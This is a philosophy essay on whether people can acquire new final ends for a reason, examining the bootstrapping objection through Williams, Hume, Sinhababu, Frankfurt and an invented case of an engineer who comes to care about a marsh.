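# Can People Acquire New Final Ends? The Bootstrapping Objection and the Replies to It

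## What is the bootstrapping objection to new final ends?

A final end is something a person pursues for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. People often pursue a friendship, a craft, a child's welfare or the survival of a language this way, but rarely money. They also seem to acquire new final ends. Adults take up causes and come to love places or subjects that once didn't interest them, and many would say they had good reason to. According to the bootstrapping objection, they are wrong to think they had a reason. The argument is that whatever appeals to a person has to appeal to something she already cares about. She might come to have a final end unconnected to anything she cared about before, but she could not have come to it for a reason. The dispute belongs to ethics, metaethics and the philosophy of action, and it depends on what caring is, where value comes from and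 how much the will can do.

A care is a lasting attachment that shows in what a person wants, feels and notices. A final care is one whose object is a final end. In *Five Theses About Caring*, Smuts argues that to care is to value, that some animals care, and that caring cannot be reduced to belief, desire or emotion. If he is right, coming to believe that opera is valuable is not the same as coming to care about it, so explaining the belief does not explain the care. It also follows that caring as such does not require a considered judgment that the object deserves it, since animals presumably make no such judgments.

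The phrase "for its own sake" is hard to define. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, considers several tests for final valuing and finds a counterexample to each. Strong feeling is not a reliable test, because people scowl at a car that breaks down just after a repair, even when they have a second car at home. Irreplaceability is not one either. Candace loses a ring that her partner got from a grandmother, and no substitute would serve, but she values the ring only for the joy her partner takes in it. Tenen looks instead at a person's reasons for protecting, seeking out or cherishing a thing. She values it non-finally if those reasons always rest on a desire that it cause or help make up something else, and for its own sake if she tends to see at least some reasons that don't rest on such a desire.

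Tenen gives the example of someone who cherishes an heirloom quilt for its own sake because her grandmother sewed it. He acknowledges that not every philosopher accepts this description. But if it is correct, a final care can derive from an earlier care without being a means to anything. A final care then need not be independent of everything the person cared about before, and the objection applies only to final cares that are also new in a stricter sense.

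### A case, and some cases that only resemble it

In an invented case, an engineer takes a contract to drain a marsh so that the county can build on it. She has no interest in wetlands; she wants to do the job well, pay off her house and be home by winter. Over months of surveying, she learns which channels fill first after rain and where the snipe nest, and she comes to dread the arrival of the pumps. She now wants the marsh to go on existing, even if she could never return and nobody else ever went there. It would be odd to say that she wants this as a means to paying off her house, since it may lose her the contract.

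Small changes would make this case more ordinary. If she learns that the marsh holds floodwater back from the town where her sister lives, and wants to keep it for her sister's sake, she has found a new means to an old end. If she learns that the peat will sink once it dries and crack any foundations laid on it, she has new information relevant to an end she had all along, which was to do the job well. If she had long wanted a quiet place of her own, with no clear idea of what it would be like, and the marsh turns out to be the place, she has made an old end more specific.

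In *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) treats such moves as ordinary practical reasoning. A man who wants a gin and tonic and learns that the bottle in front of him holds petrol finds he has no reason to drink from it. A person who wants entertainment can work out what would make an evening entertaining. A motivation the person already has explains why the new aim attracts her.

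In such cases the earlier motivation *grounds* the new end, which means that it gives the agent her reason for having that end and does not merely cause it. A fever or a colleague's beautiful speech could leave the engineer devoted to the marsh without anything in her earlier cares having given her a reason. Williams takes a case of this kind from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave hates everything about military life, and his family presses him to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Their rhetoric might move him so much that he comes to want to enlist and to believe he has reason to. Williams observes that this would not satisfy anyone who thinks Owen had a reason all along, since such a person needs Owen to reach that wish and belief by considering the matter correctly. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, likewise separates the question of what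 in a person's earlier self brought her later self about from the question of which self's values set the standard for the other's.

The engineer comes to the marsh with a motivational set, Williams's term for everything in an agent that can already move her. He allows "desire" as a formal label for all of it but warns that the label hides habits of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties to particular people, and projects. None of it has to be selfish. How far the set extends is disputed. The essential issue in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (Finlay 2009) is whether the set includes dispositions, and on the widest reading it includes anything in a person's psychology that bears on what could motivate her.

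Even on the widest reading, the engineer's care for the marsh was new, so long as we distinguish what caused it from what grounded it. On that reading, her motivational set already included a disposition to come to care about a marsh after some months in one, because that is what happened. It can therefore seem that her care was never new and that there is no problem to solve. But Williams himself says that an element of the set which the agent does not know about gives her a reason only if it could help to form a question that her action would answer. An unconscious wish may fail that condition and still explain what she does. A disposition to be won over by marshes looks much the same. It helps to explain why the engineer changed, but she could not have cited it, in June or in September, as what made the marsh worth caring about.

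### The argument

With these terms in place, the objection is an argument with three premises.

1. A final care is intelligible only if something, as the agent sees it, makes its object worth caring about.
2. Nothing can look worth caring about to her except through what she already cares about.
3. Nothing she already cares about grounds a truly new final care.

According to the bootstrapping objection, a person's truly new final care cannot be understood as her own response to reasons. For the argument not to be too easy to escape, "what she already cares about" has to cover her whole motivational set, including her loyalties and emotional habits.

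The name comes from the image of someone lifting herself by her own bootstraps. Callard quotes a similar image from Nietzsche, who scoffed at the wish to pull oneself into existence "by the hair". Philosophers of action also use the name for a different objection, which Michael Bratman made standard, that intending to do something cannot create a reason to do it. In *The Bootstrapping Objection*, Piller (2013) describes the general worry that if attitudes were reasons, people could make anything rational just by acquiring the attitude, though he thinks the objection fails in all its versions. *You Only Get Out What You Put In* (2025) defends desire-based theories of what people ought to do against a bootstrapping charge. Those debates are about whether an attitude someone already has can supply a reason, whereas the objection to new final ends is about whether a reason, which would have to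 come first, could lead anyone to the attitude.

To see why one might believe premise 1, suppose the engineer could say nothing in the marsh's favor. She does not find it beautiful, its age does not impress her, and she is indifferent to the birds, but she cannot bear the thought of the pumps. Other people would probably take this for a compulsion, and she might too. "Intelligible" here means making sense from her own point of view. Her state could have a good scientific explanation and still not be intelligible in this sense.

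How much support premise 1 needs depends on what valuing is, and the accounts Tenen surveys differ. For Samuel Scheffler, valuing something non-instrumentally includes believing that it is good or worthy and tending to experience one's emotions about it as merited. Michael Smith takes valuing to be believing that one has a normative reason. If caring is valuing in either of these senses, the premise is close to true by definition. David Lewis takes valuing to be desiring to desire, which a person could do without thinking about the object's worth. On his account, the premise needs a separate argument. Smuts's claim that animals care also counts against a demanding version of the premise, but it is compatible with a weaker one, on which the object must seem good to the creature in some way, even if the creature can't put it into words.

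The objection depends mostly on premise 2. The best-known support for that premise comes from Williams, though he is arguing against a slightly different target, the idea of an external reason, which a person has whatever her motives are. A believer in external reasons must hold that the agent would reach the missing motive if she deliberated correctly, wherever she started. Williams replies that there is "no motivation for the agent to deliberate from". She would have to reach the new motive rationally from her old ones, yet it could not be related to them in any of the ways that make up ordinary deliberation. If it were, she would have had an internal reason from the beginning.

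The engineer's case shows why the objection is appealing. If asked why the marsh is worth caring about, she may mention its age, the way it regulates itself, or the snipe. Each answer seems to matter to her only if she already has some regard for old things, self-sustaining systems or living creatures. A fact about the marsh that connected with nothing she already cared about would not move her to care about the marsh.

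Callard makes a similar point about endorsing values. A person has only her present values to judge by, so she can endorse only what she already values. She may still notice gaps in her values, as when a woman with feminist commitments concludes that she ought to value a form of activism she doesn't care about. In Callard's view, her judgement about what she ought to value has then changed, but she may remain as indifferent to the activism as before.

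A quicker argument for premise 2 starts from the bestowal account, the view that things matter to a person because she cares about them. If the marsh matters to the engineer because she cares about it, then before she cared, it had no importance to her that she could notice, so that importance could not have been her reason to start caring.

Premise 3 mostly explains what "truly new" means. If an earlier care had given the engineer her reason, the new one would be an extension of it, as with the quilt. The premise does not guarantee that any cares are truly new. The engineer's story suggests that some are, but someone could accept every detail and still suspect that an older attachment lay behind her new care.

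Another weakness in the argument is that the word "through" is ambiguous. Old cares might supply the engineer's reason for valuing the marsh, or they might only put her in a position to see one. Her pride in accurate work took her out to the gauges at dawn, and without it she would have seen very little, but accuracy is not what she values in the marsh. Premise 2 is quite plausible if "through" means only that old cares direct a person's attention and help her notice reasons. Quigley (2015), in *Caring and the Apprehension of Value*, makes the related claim that the capacity to care emotionally about others enables and improves the experience of other people as mattering. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths tend to have trouble grasping that the point of rules against harming people is to protect their welfare. John Davenport (2013), in *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional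 Necessity*, likewise allows that much of what makes a goal worthwhile may become clear only after a person has committed herself to some things, but he adds that this does not show that her caring grounds the value.

But on that mild reading the conclusion no longer follows. The engineer's old cares could help the marsh look worth caring about without any of them being her reason to care about it. All three premises would then be true of her new care, and it would still make sense. The conclusion follows only on the strong reading of premise 2, on which old cares must supply the reason itself. Quigley's claim about emotional capacities does not support that reading.

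### Where the replies part from the argument

Someone who accepts *blindness* rejects premise 1. On this view, some final cares begin from causes alone, without any reason the agent could see, and can still be fully her own. The months of early light and cold water caused the engineer to care about the marsh. She now finds plenty to praise in it, but the praise came after the attachment and did not produce it. A defender of blindness can agree that her care was not a response to reasons, but he denies that this makes anything wrong with it.

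A defender of *proto-cares* can accept the reasoning but deny that it applies to anyone, because no actual care fits premise 3. A proto-care is an unformed care that a person has from the start, and a seemingly new care is a development or more specific form of it. Perhaps the engineer always had some vague tenderness towards living things, or towards whatever gets along without people, and the marsh gave it a more definite form. A proto-care must be the sort of thing that could give her a reason, since a bare disposition to change would count only as a cause.

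Two further replies reject premise 2, but the usual terms for them are confusing. "Projection" has two nearly opposite senses. In one, a person projects *value* onto an object. This is the bestowal account, which is therefore also called projectivism, and it supports premise 2. In the other, a person's will projects an *end* by setting itself a new goal in light of a value that none of her earlier desires favoured. Davenport uses the word in this second sense. He describes projective motivation as a process of the will, distinct from an instant decision, in which people generate new motivation in response to considerations that seem to justify it. In his earlier book *Will as Commitment and Resolve* (2007), the grounds for projecting new ends are objective values worth caring about, so his *projective account* assumes the objective values that a projectivist about value denies. On his account,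 the engineer grasped that the marsh was worth protecting and then made its protection her end, though none of her earlier desires favoured it.

"Discovery" also has two senses. According to the *discovery account*, a new care can be a response to a value that the agent finds in the object and did not put there. On this account, the engineer came to care about the marsh by seeing its worth, without a separate act of will. Harry Frankfurt, whose writings on caring Davenport is answering, means instead that a person discovers what she already cares about, and with it the limits on what she can bring herself to will, which he calls volitional necessities. If the engineer sits down to sign the order for the pumps and cannot do it, she has discovered a fact about herself. Neither this discovery nor the feeling of having found a value settles whether the marsh deserves her devotion. Quigley writes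 freely of caring as revealing values, but remarks that he could as easily have used the language of consistent invention and projection without affecting his claims.

Both of these ways of rejecting premise 2 depend on a further assumption. In his review of R. Jay Wallace's *Normativity and the Will*, Davenport says that rationalists (philosophers who think that judgements of value can themselves explain motivation) have to assume a basic norm of rationality that people should adjust their desires to their evaluative beliefs. This norm has to govern the adoption of final ends as well as the choice of means. A follower of Williams will ask why such a norm should bind someone whose existing motives do not favour the end in question.

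The last reply is that people can *learn to value gradually*. It challenges an assumption behind the word "already", since premises 2 and 3 treat the engineer as either caring or not caring at any given time. In June, though, she was staying at the gauges an hour longer than the work required. She had begun to see something in the place, though she saw it badly and would have been embarrassed to say what it was. She was not indifferent, but she did not yet care as she did by September. Callard defends a reply of this kind against the dilemma that a new value either follows from a person's old ones, and so is not new, or does not follow from them, and so is not her own doing. The reply depends on the engineer's state in June being a real condition that can give her a reason to go on looking. If she was only wavering between caring and not caring, the objection applies to the moment she stopped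 wavering.

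## Can reasoning produce a final desire that no earlier desire supports?

The bootstrapping objection depends on premise 2, the claim that a person can see something as worth caring about only through what she already cares about. The strongest support for it comes from David Hume, who wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", by which he meant desires and emotions. On his view, reasoning deals with what is true or false, and a desire is neither. Wallace (2006), in *Cómo argumentar sobre la razón práctica*, the Spanish translation of a 1990 article, takes Hume to mean that desires do not represent the world as being a certain way. If so, no fact about the world could show that a desire is false.

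Suppose the engineer works out that the pumps will leave the snipe without food. This gives her something to do if she already wants the snipe to live, but otherwise it is just another fact about the marsh. Humeans think all practical reasoning is like this. It can transfer motivation from one object to another, but only if the motivation already exists. Caring about something requires having some desires about it, so if reasoning can't produce a new final desire, it can't produce a new final care either.

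### Williams on deliberation

Williams defends a version of this view in *Internal and external reasons*, but he gives reasoning a larger role than Hume's slogan suggests. He rejects what he calls the sub-Humean model, on which a person has a reason to do something only if it is a means to satisfying one of her desires. Besides finding means to her ends, she can deliberate about how to fit two aims into one week, or which of two conflicting loyalties matters more to her. She can also lose a desire by imagining in more detail what it would be like to get what she wants. Williams adds that imagination can create "new possibilities and new desires" in the same way.

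That remark makes it awkward to cite Williams in support of premise 2. If imagination can create new desires, perhaps the engineer imagined her way into caring about the marsh. A defender of the premise could reply that imagination only shows a person how a thing bears on what she already cares about, but Williams does not say this. He says that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from "inspiration and conversion". *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* attributes this partly to his view that imagination, rather than rules, guides deliberation. Williams is happy with the vagueness because, for him, it only means that it is sometimes unclear whether a person has a reason. The bootstrapping objection needs a sharper line between the new cares a person could have reached from her motivational set and those she couldn't.

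Williams argues against external reasons, the kind a person would have whatever her motives, on the ground that reasons must be able to explain actions. If something is a reason for acting, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did. Owen Wingrave's family think he has a reason to join the army. If they are right, they were right before he had any wish to enlist, so the truth of their claim can't by itself explain his enlisting. Perhaps he enlists because he comes to believe them. But a man who believes that family honour gives him a reason to enlist already has some disposition to act on it, and feelings to match, so he now has an internal reason. Anything distinctive about external reasons would have to lie in how he came to believe this. Williams objects that Owen has no existing motive from which his deliberation could start.

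They might reply that rational people are already disposed to do whatever they believe they have reason to do. Owen could start with that disposition, add the new belief and end up with a new motive. Williams answers that if Owen's belief that he has a reason is a belief that rational deliberation would motivate him, someone still has to explain how deliberation could do that. Owen's readiness to act on the belief does not help to show that it is true.

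Most readers take Williams to start from the claim that reasons must be able to motivate. Finlay argues that he actually starts from an analysis of the concept of a reason. On that reading, Williams's argument is about when it is correct to say that Owen has a reason. It then supports premise 2 less directly, because premise 2 is about what could come to look worthwhile to Owen.

Williams is also cautious about claims to know what a motivational set lacks. A man who needs medicine may persistently and convincingly deny any interest in his health. Williams concludes that if the man really has none, and neither false belief nor poor deliberation explains this, he has no internal reason to take the medicine. But Williams notes that people who say the man does have a reason often suppose that at some level he must want to be well. It is similarly tempting to explain an apparently new desire by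 supposing a hidden desire behind it.

### The desire-out, desire-in principle

Wallace calls the Humean claim about reasoning the "desire-out, desire-in" principle. It holds that whenever a process of thought leads to a desire, one can trace it back to a further desire, which fixed the basic evaluations from which the thinking began. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) says that reasoning can conclude in a change to a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises. He also claims that action always requires a desire and never requires any mental state besides a desire and a belief about means. He thinks this claim about action is not enough for a Humean, because if reasoning could produce desires without drawing on earlier ones, reason would be the master of desire even though people still acted on their desires.

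His principle is less ambitious than Hume's slogan in that he presents it as a truth about what humans are psychologically capable of, and he thinks agents with a different psychology are possible. So he has to defend it by showing that it fits how people deliberate, rather than by analysing the concept of desire.

Others have looked for a quicker proof, starting from what it is to have a goal. People normally give up a belief when they learn that it doesn't match the world, but when they learn that the world doesn't match a goal, they keep the goal and try to change the world. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Since beliefs have the wrong direction of fit to be goals, anyone who acts intentionally must also have a desire. Wallace, who credits Michael Smith with the clearest statement of this argument, accepts this conclusion. But the argument shows only that a desire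 is present when a person acts, and that desire could still result from reasoning that didn't start from a desire.

Thomas Nagel had allowed for this in *The Possibility of Altruism*. He agreed that anyone who pursues a goal thereby has a desire for it, but distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over a person, from motivated desires, which she arrives at by decision and after deliberation. If the engineer wants to save the marsh because she has concluded that it is worth saving, she has that desire when she refuses to sign the order, but it may have come from her conclusion.

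As Wallace points out, many desires fit neither description. The standing desires that people owe to their moral education don't assail them as thirst does, and few people reached them by deliberating. He therefore classifies desires by how one can explain them. A desire is motivated if the person's other attitudes justify it and she has it because of them. In his example, Wotan wants to buy food because he wants to eat and believes there is nothing in the house. Strictly, these attitudes justify only Wotan's belief that buying food is desirable. The justification extends to his desire only if rationality requires people to want what they judge desirable. As Davenport observed, rationalists have to assume this norm. Wallace thinks Hume was in a poor position to reject it. Hume noted that people stop wanting to do something once they stop believing it will get them what they are after, and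 this looks like adjusting a desire to a judgement about what is worth doing.

Humeans can accept motivated desires, but they disagree with rationalists about where the justifications end. Wotan wants to buy food because he wants to eat, and perhaps he wants to eat because he wants to stay alive. On the Humean view, the series ends with something he values only because he wants it, and nothing justifies that want. Wallace adds that the want does not justify the valuing either, since people are not rationally required to value whatever they happen to want.

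This causes trouble for a Humean who raises the bootstrapping objection. On his own account, the engineer's oldest final ends have no more justification than her newest one. If a final care is unintelligible without a reason, he has to explain why her love of her sister is exempt. He could say that she has always had this love and so made no transition, but she must have acquired it at some point, presumably in childhood.

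Smith also argues for the principle itself. A motivated desire is one that a person has for a reason, and he says that having a reason for a desire means having some end that the desire promotes. Having an end means desiring something, so whatever motivates a desire must include another desire. Wallace points out that this argument assumes that anything that rationally explains a desire must itself be a motive. Some cases fit this assumption. A man might want to enjoy running because the enjoyment would get him out of the house and improve his health. But when the engineer explains why she wants the marsh to survive, she talks about the marsh, not about the benefits of wanting it to survive. Her reason is more like a reason for belief. Wet pavements are a reason to believe that it has rained, whether or not the belief promotes anyone's ends. Smith would need to show that reasons for desires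 can't work the same way.

Citing Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is" doesn't help the Humean. A rationalist thinks that a person can sometimes reason from a fact, such as that an action would relieve someone's pain, to the conclusion that the action is desirable, and from there to a desire. A ban on all such reasoning would refute the rationalist. But, as Wallace says, an argument for the ban would already have to be an argument against the rationalist's view of practical reason, so the Humean can't take the ban as given.

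### Roberta and the simplest explanation

Since these short proofs fail, the best case for the principle is probably Sinhababu's argument from explanation. He tries to explain apparent exceptions with fewer kinds of mental process than his opponents need. In *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018), he argues more broadly that Humean psychology best explains how people think and feel as well as how they act.

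His most relevant example comes from Stephen Darwall. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, only vaguely aware that poverty exists. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who suffer from brown lung disease, earn low wages and work for employers who break the law to keep out unions. The film shocks and dismays her, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall holds that no earlier desire need explain this. Roberta became vividly aware of the workers' suffering, took it as a reason to help and formed a desire to do so.

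Sinhababu replies that Roberta's shock is evidence of an earlier desire. Desires move people to act, but they also cause displeasure when a person sees vivid images of what she doesn't want, or learns that she is less likely to get what she wants. Someone who wanted other people not to suffer, and who had overestimated how happy they were, would feel just what Roberta feels. Darwall objects that she didn't see the film as an opportunity to satisfy a wish to relieve suffering. Sinhababu agrees, but says she didn't need that wish, because the film was bad news to someone who wanted people not to suffer. Darwall also asks why, if she had such a desire, she thought so little about suffering before. Sinhababu answers that he strongly wants his mother not to come to harm, but rarely thinks about it because she is healthy and lives somewhere safe.

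Sinhababu treats the sense of duty in the same way. Suppose a lecturer has promised to return his students' papers in the morning, and friends invite him to a party. He stays in to mark, and says that he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Sinhababu thinks the lecturer is still moved by a desire, namely an aversion to leaving the obligation unmet. This would explain why he feels anxious at the thought of breaking his promise and relieved if someone releases him from it. Any theory of motivation needs aversions anyway, to explain why a person surrounded by bees gets up and moves, so there is no need to suppose that a belief about duty creates motivation by itself.

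Simplicity gives some reason to prefer the Humean account. Both sides agree that some motivation starts from desire, as in hunger, thirst and lust, but there is no equally uncontroversial example of reasoning that creates a desire from beliefs alone. If Roberta's case fits either account, adding a second kind of process seems unnecessary. But simplicity settles the question only if the Humean account explains the details equally well, and it is not clear what evidence could count against the claim that Roberta had a desire for eighteen years without showing any sign of it.

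Sinhababu offers further support by imagining a man, Pinkerton, who sees the same film just as vividly, dislikes working-class people, has a streak of sadism and ends up wanting to work for the company's anti-union thugs. Something in Roberta other than the film must explain why she reacted differently. It need not have been a desire, though. Perhaps she could recognise suffering as bad and Pinkerton could not. Sinhababu allows in a footnote that anti-Humeans may replace the desire in this example with whatever mental state they think moves people, so the example does not settle what that state is.

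Roberta is also an easy case for the Humean, since most people have some general wish that others not suffer. The engineer is a harder case. Suppose that two years earlier she had watched from close by as another marsh was drained over several weeks, and had been bored. If she had wanted marshes to survive, or wild birds to keep their nesting grounds, the sight should have upset her, according to Sinhababu's own account of what desires do. Her dread of the pumps in September is good evidence that she has such a desire then, but poor evidence that she had it in May.

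One could look for something weaker than a desire in the engineer. *The Origin of Ends* (2005) quotes Peter Railton on a fool who has no wish to lead a more reflective life. Railton thinks that learning about Socrates could not engage the fool unless his motivational set already contained some potential positive sentiment to draw on. This is plausible, and the same is probably true of the engineer. But a potential sentiment is not yet a desire that could be a premise of her reasoning. It may only be a disposition to be won over, which would cause her to care without being her reason for caring.

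Sinhababu could also say that her new desire was not a conclusion of reasoning. Months of pleasant mornings may have produced it, much as missing lunch produces hunger. Her case would then be consistent with his principle, which applies only to reasoning. But we could no longer use the principle to judge whether her care made sense.

### What could reason require?

Christine Korsgaard argues that Humean doubts about whether reason can motivate people always rest on doubts about whether principles of reason have enough content to tell people what to do. People often fail to act on supposed principles of reason, but reasons only have to motivate people insofar as they are rational. An exhausted person may fail to take an obvious means to her end, and nobody concludes that taking the means to one's ends isn't part of being rational. Whether a principle would move a rational person therefore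 depends on whether following it is part of being rational, and a sceptic has to argue that it isn't.

Wallace agrees with much of this but finds it too quick. Rationalists also claim that principles of reason explain why people come to have certain motives, and one can't establish this by defining a rational person as someone who has those motives. The argument from direction of fit seemed to rule such explanations out, so it needed a separate answer. With that answer, Korsgaard's point is more secure, but she has still only removed a general obstacle. As Davenport notes in his review of *Normativity and the Will*, the demand that moral requirements be capable of guiding conduct leads to Humean conclusions only if all motivation traces back to desires that reason did not guide, which the demand itself leaves open.

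Nagel and Korsgaard think that Humeans already rely on a principle of reason when they explain why people want the means to their ends. Nagel imagines someone whose thirst makes him want to put a coin in a pencil sharpener. His thirst causes this desire, but the desire isn't rational, whereas wanting to put the coin in a drinks machine would be. If it takes a norm of reason to tell these cases apart, perhaps other norms can move people too. In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay (2023) denies that a norm is needed. He analyses desiring an end as being motivated to bring it about, which he analyses as engaging in mental activity aimed at bringing it about. A thirsty person who took no interest in getting a drink would hardly count as wanting one. If Finlay is right, wanting the means is part of wanting the end, so rationalists can't use it as a precedent for other norms moving people.

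Korsgaard has also objected that Humeans make irrational action impossible, because they think both that people do whatever promises to satisfy their desires best and that doing so is rational. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* replies by distinguishing a desire's motivational force at a given moment from its standing strength. Humeans can then call a person irrational when she acts on the desire that is most forceful at the moment instead of on what she wants more in general.

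Some Humeans may have accepted a rational principle about the content of desires without noticing. Jian (2021) argues that Humeans who reject misinformed desires, such as the desire to drink petrol that one mistakes for gin, rely on a feasibility principle for desire, which is a partly substantive rule of reason. If so, reason can criticise some desires. But a rule for discarding a desire for petrol is much weaker than a rule that would give the engineer a desire to save the marsh.

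Such a rule is easier to imagine for some ends than for others. In one version of Nagel's argument, as Wallace reconstructs it, a person who refuses to see relieving someone else's pain as desirable commits himself to solipsism, roughly the view that other people are not real in the way that he is. If that works, everyone has a rational route to caring about other people's pain, whatever they wanted before. It is hard to imagine a corresponding argument about marshes. The engineer's colleague has read the same gauges and seen the same birds, and he doesn't care what happens to them. He might be missing something, but he doesn't seem to be contradicting himself. Williams complains that people who accuse others of irrationality in such cases are engaged in "bluff", and that they mean the other person is selfish or cruel, or that things would be better if he felt otherwise.

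Most new final ends seem to be like the marsh. People take up astronomy or the cello, and say that these are worth taking up, without thinking that everyone else is irrational for not doing so. A requirement to desire things as much as one judges them desirable is too demanding here, unless merely being glad that cellos exist is enough to meet it. Rationalists could say instead that judging an end worthwhile makes it reasonable to adopt, but not required. That is more believable, but then something other than the reasoning has to explain why the engineer came to care about the marsh and her colleague, who may agree that it is valuable, did not.

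### Conversion and insensitivity

John McDowell accepts that perhaps no amount of deliberation could take Owen from his present motives to a new one, but he denies that this refutes external reasons. Williams assumed that if Owen has an external reason, correct deliberation would have to bring him to see it. McDowell suggests that learning to deliberate correctly might be a result of the change in Owen's motives rather than its cause. People with a good upbringing see certain considerations as reasons. Someone who missed that upbringing might need something like a conversion to see them that way, and afterwards he could rightly say that they had been reasons all along.

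This seems to me a good reply to Williams, if there are facts about which considerations are reasons.

McDowell's appeal to conversion is less help against the bootstrapping objection, because it concedes that reasoning did not produce the new motive. Rhetoric could also convert Owen, and he would feel just as sure that he now saw matters correctly. McDowell can reply that only one of the two conversions leads to a correct view, but a change can do that without being a response to anything. For the engineer's care to be her response to a reason, the marsh's worth would have to play some part in causing her to care, perhaps through emotion or perception. Calling the change a "conversion" doesn't establish whether it did.

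Elijah Millgram argues against Williams with the case of an insensitive man who doesn't notice when he has hurt people, and whose friendships are poorer for it. He seems to have reasons to behave differently, but he lacks the sensitivity to appreciate them. Asking what he would want if he deliberated well doesn't help, since a version of him who could appreciate these reasons would no longer be insensitive.

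A Humean will first ask whether the man wants close friends. If he does, someone could tell him that he is driving them away, and he would have an ordinary internal reason to change. So the case has to be one where he doesn't want close friends, or doesn't want the kind he is missing. Williams would then say that the man has no reason to change, though his life might go better if he did, and neither side seems able to persuade the other. Even if Millgram is right, a reason the man can't appreciate could not have led him to a new end. Premise 1 requires something that makes the object worth caring about as the agent sees it.

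A kind of reasoning that leads to new ends without starting from old ones would refute the Humean. Instrumentalism is the view that all practical reasoning is about how to get what one already wants. In his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, Millgram attributes its popularity mainly to the lack of clearly described alternatives, and he sets out three forms of reasoning that he takes to be alternatives. This is the right way to attack the desire-out, desire-in principle, since a single successful example would refute it.

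### Coherence among desires

Smith earlier argued that only a desire can motivate a desire, but he also describes one way reasoning might produce a new final desire. Sinhababu notes that the Humean theory in Smith's *The Moral Problem* contains nothing like the desire-out, desire-in principle. Smith thinks that deliberating well includes trying to make one's desires systematically justifiable, much as people look for a general principle behind their particular moral judgements. Suppose the engineer wants an old chapel, an orchard and a local dialect to survive, each for its own sake. She notices what they have in common and comes to want, also for its own sake, that old things nobody planned should survive. This general desire makes better sense of the desires she already had, and it also applies to the marsh. She does not have it merely because it would help save the chapel, and she did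 not derive it from a still more general desire.

If people do reason like this, they can reach final desires that are more than means to old ends. But her desires about the chapel, the orchard and the dialect are among the premises, so Sinhababu's principle allows this reasoning. Those desires also supply her reason for the new one, so it isn't new in the sense of premise 3. Smith has shown that earlier cares can ground more than one might have thought, but not that reasoning can produce a final desire without them.

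She also probably does not have to reason this way. *Why Prefer a System of Desires* argues that rational deliberation does not require making one's desires systematically justifiable. The engineer could love the chapel, the orchard and the dialect without having a view about old things in general. She could also make her desires more coherent by giving one up. If she extends them because she wants her concerns to be coherent, that want is another desire among the premises.

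Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses an argument that no cognitive system could learn its final values. According to the argument, learning requires correction by some standard, and any standard a system used to correct a supposedly final value would have been its real final value all along. Petersen answers that a final value can be vague, and that a system can learn by making it more specific. Perhaps Scrooge, for example, always wanted happiness and changed his mind about what it was. Petersen adds that beliefs and ends can correct one another in the search for overall coherence, with none immune to revision. He admits, however, that coherence might then be the one fixed final goal, and that nobody could pursue it without already having other aims. He may concede too much, since a reader can revise her opinion of a poem by rereading it, and it isn't obvious that the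 standard she uses is an end of her own.

### What follows for premise 2

The Humean argument shows that reasoning needs somewhere to start. If all practical reasoning consists in finding means, making ends more specific, fitting aims together or looking for coherence among them, then every desire it produces gets its support from desires the person already had. The argument does not show that these are the only kinds of practical reasoning. Sinhababu makes a good case that they are, but it depends on there being no clear example of another kind. The rationalists' best candidates for such an example concern pain and prudence.

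Premise 2 covers every way in which something could come to look worth caring about, while the desire-out, desire-in principle covers only reasoning. To get from the principle to the premise, the Humean must add that a person can respond to a reason only by reasoning her way to a conclusion. This is not true of belief. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain has a good reason to believe that it is raining, and she didn't infer it from anything she believed before. Caring may be different, because two people can see the same marsh equally clearly and only one of them comes to care, but the Humean would need a separate argument to show that it is. The engineer probably didn't reason her way from indifference to caring about the marsh, but it doesn't follow that she had no reason to care.

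## Could a new care begin with no reason for it?

According to the blindness reply, which rejects premise 1, the engineer may have had no reason to start caring about the marsh, and there is nothing wrong with that. The best-known defence is Frankfurt's *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005). Frankfurt agrees with much of premise 2 and even uses the image of a man pulling himself up by his bootstraps. But he rejects the objection's assumption that a care without a reason is unintelligible. He thinks that people generally love things without having reasons to, and that their reasons for acting come from what they love.

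### Why reasoning about what to care about can't start from nothing

Frankfurt distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. A person may idly want to flick away a crumb and not mind if the desire vanished. When she cares about something, she also wants to go on wanting it. She sees neglecting the desire as a lapse, and she will try to revive it if it starts to fade. Love is a kind of caring that she can't start or stop at will. It aims at the good of its object for the object's own sake, and no substitute for that object would do. The object could be a person, a tradition, an ideal or, presumably, a marsh.

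Suppose that in May, before any of this has happened, a friend tells the engineer that she ought to care about the marsh. To decide whether this is true, she asks whether the marsh is important. It isn't if everything would be exactly the same without it. But the marsh makes many differences, and some of them, such as the number of midges on the road, are trivial. She now has to ask which differences are important, which is the same sort of question again, and she could go on asking it forever. Frankfurt thinks that only a fact about what she already cares about can end the regress. If she cares about birds, then the difference the marsh makes to the snipe is important to her.

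Frankfurt had given a similar argument about whole lives in *The Reasons of Love* (2004). Moran (2007) quotes the main passage in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*. Someone who asks how he should live needs criteria for preferring one life to another. But settling on criteria already means judging what makes a life better, which is what he was trying to find out. Frankfurt calls the question "systematically inchoate" because nobody can say exactly what is being asked until he knows the answer. He concludes that a person has to begin with the factual question of what he does care about. Someone who suspended all his convictions to consider the matter fairly couldn't even begin. Frankfurt writes in the later lectures that "[n]o one can pull himself up by his own bootstraps."

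Frankfurt's regress argument shows that something must be important without getting its importance from something else important, since otherwise the series would never end. It doesn't show that this must be whatever a person cares about, as Frankfurt holds. A realist, who thinks that some things matter whatever anyone's attitudes are, might say that agony matters, and not because it leads to some further important difference. Frankfurt objects that nobody could rationally ground such a claim. The realist thinks that it needs no grounding, and Frankfurt's own stopping point has none either, since it is simply a fact that the engineer cares about birds.

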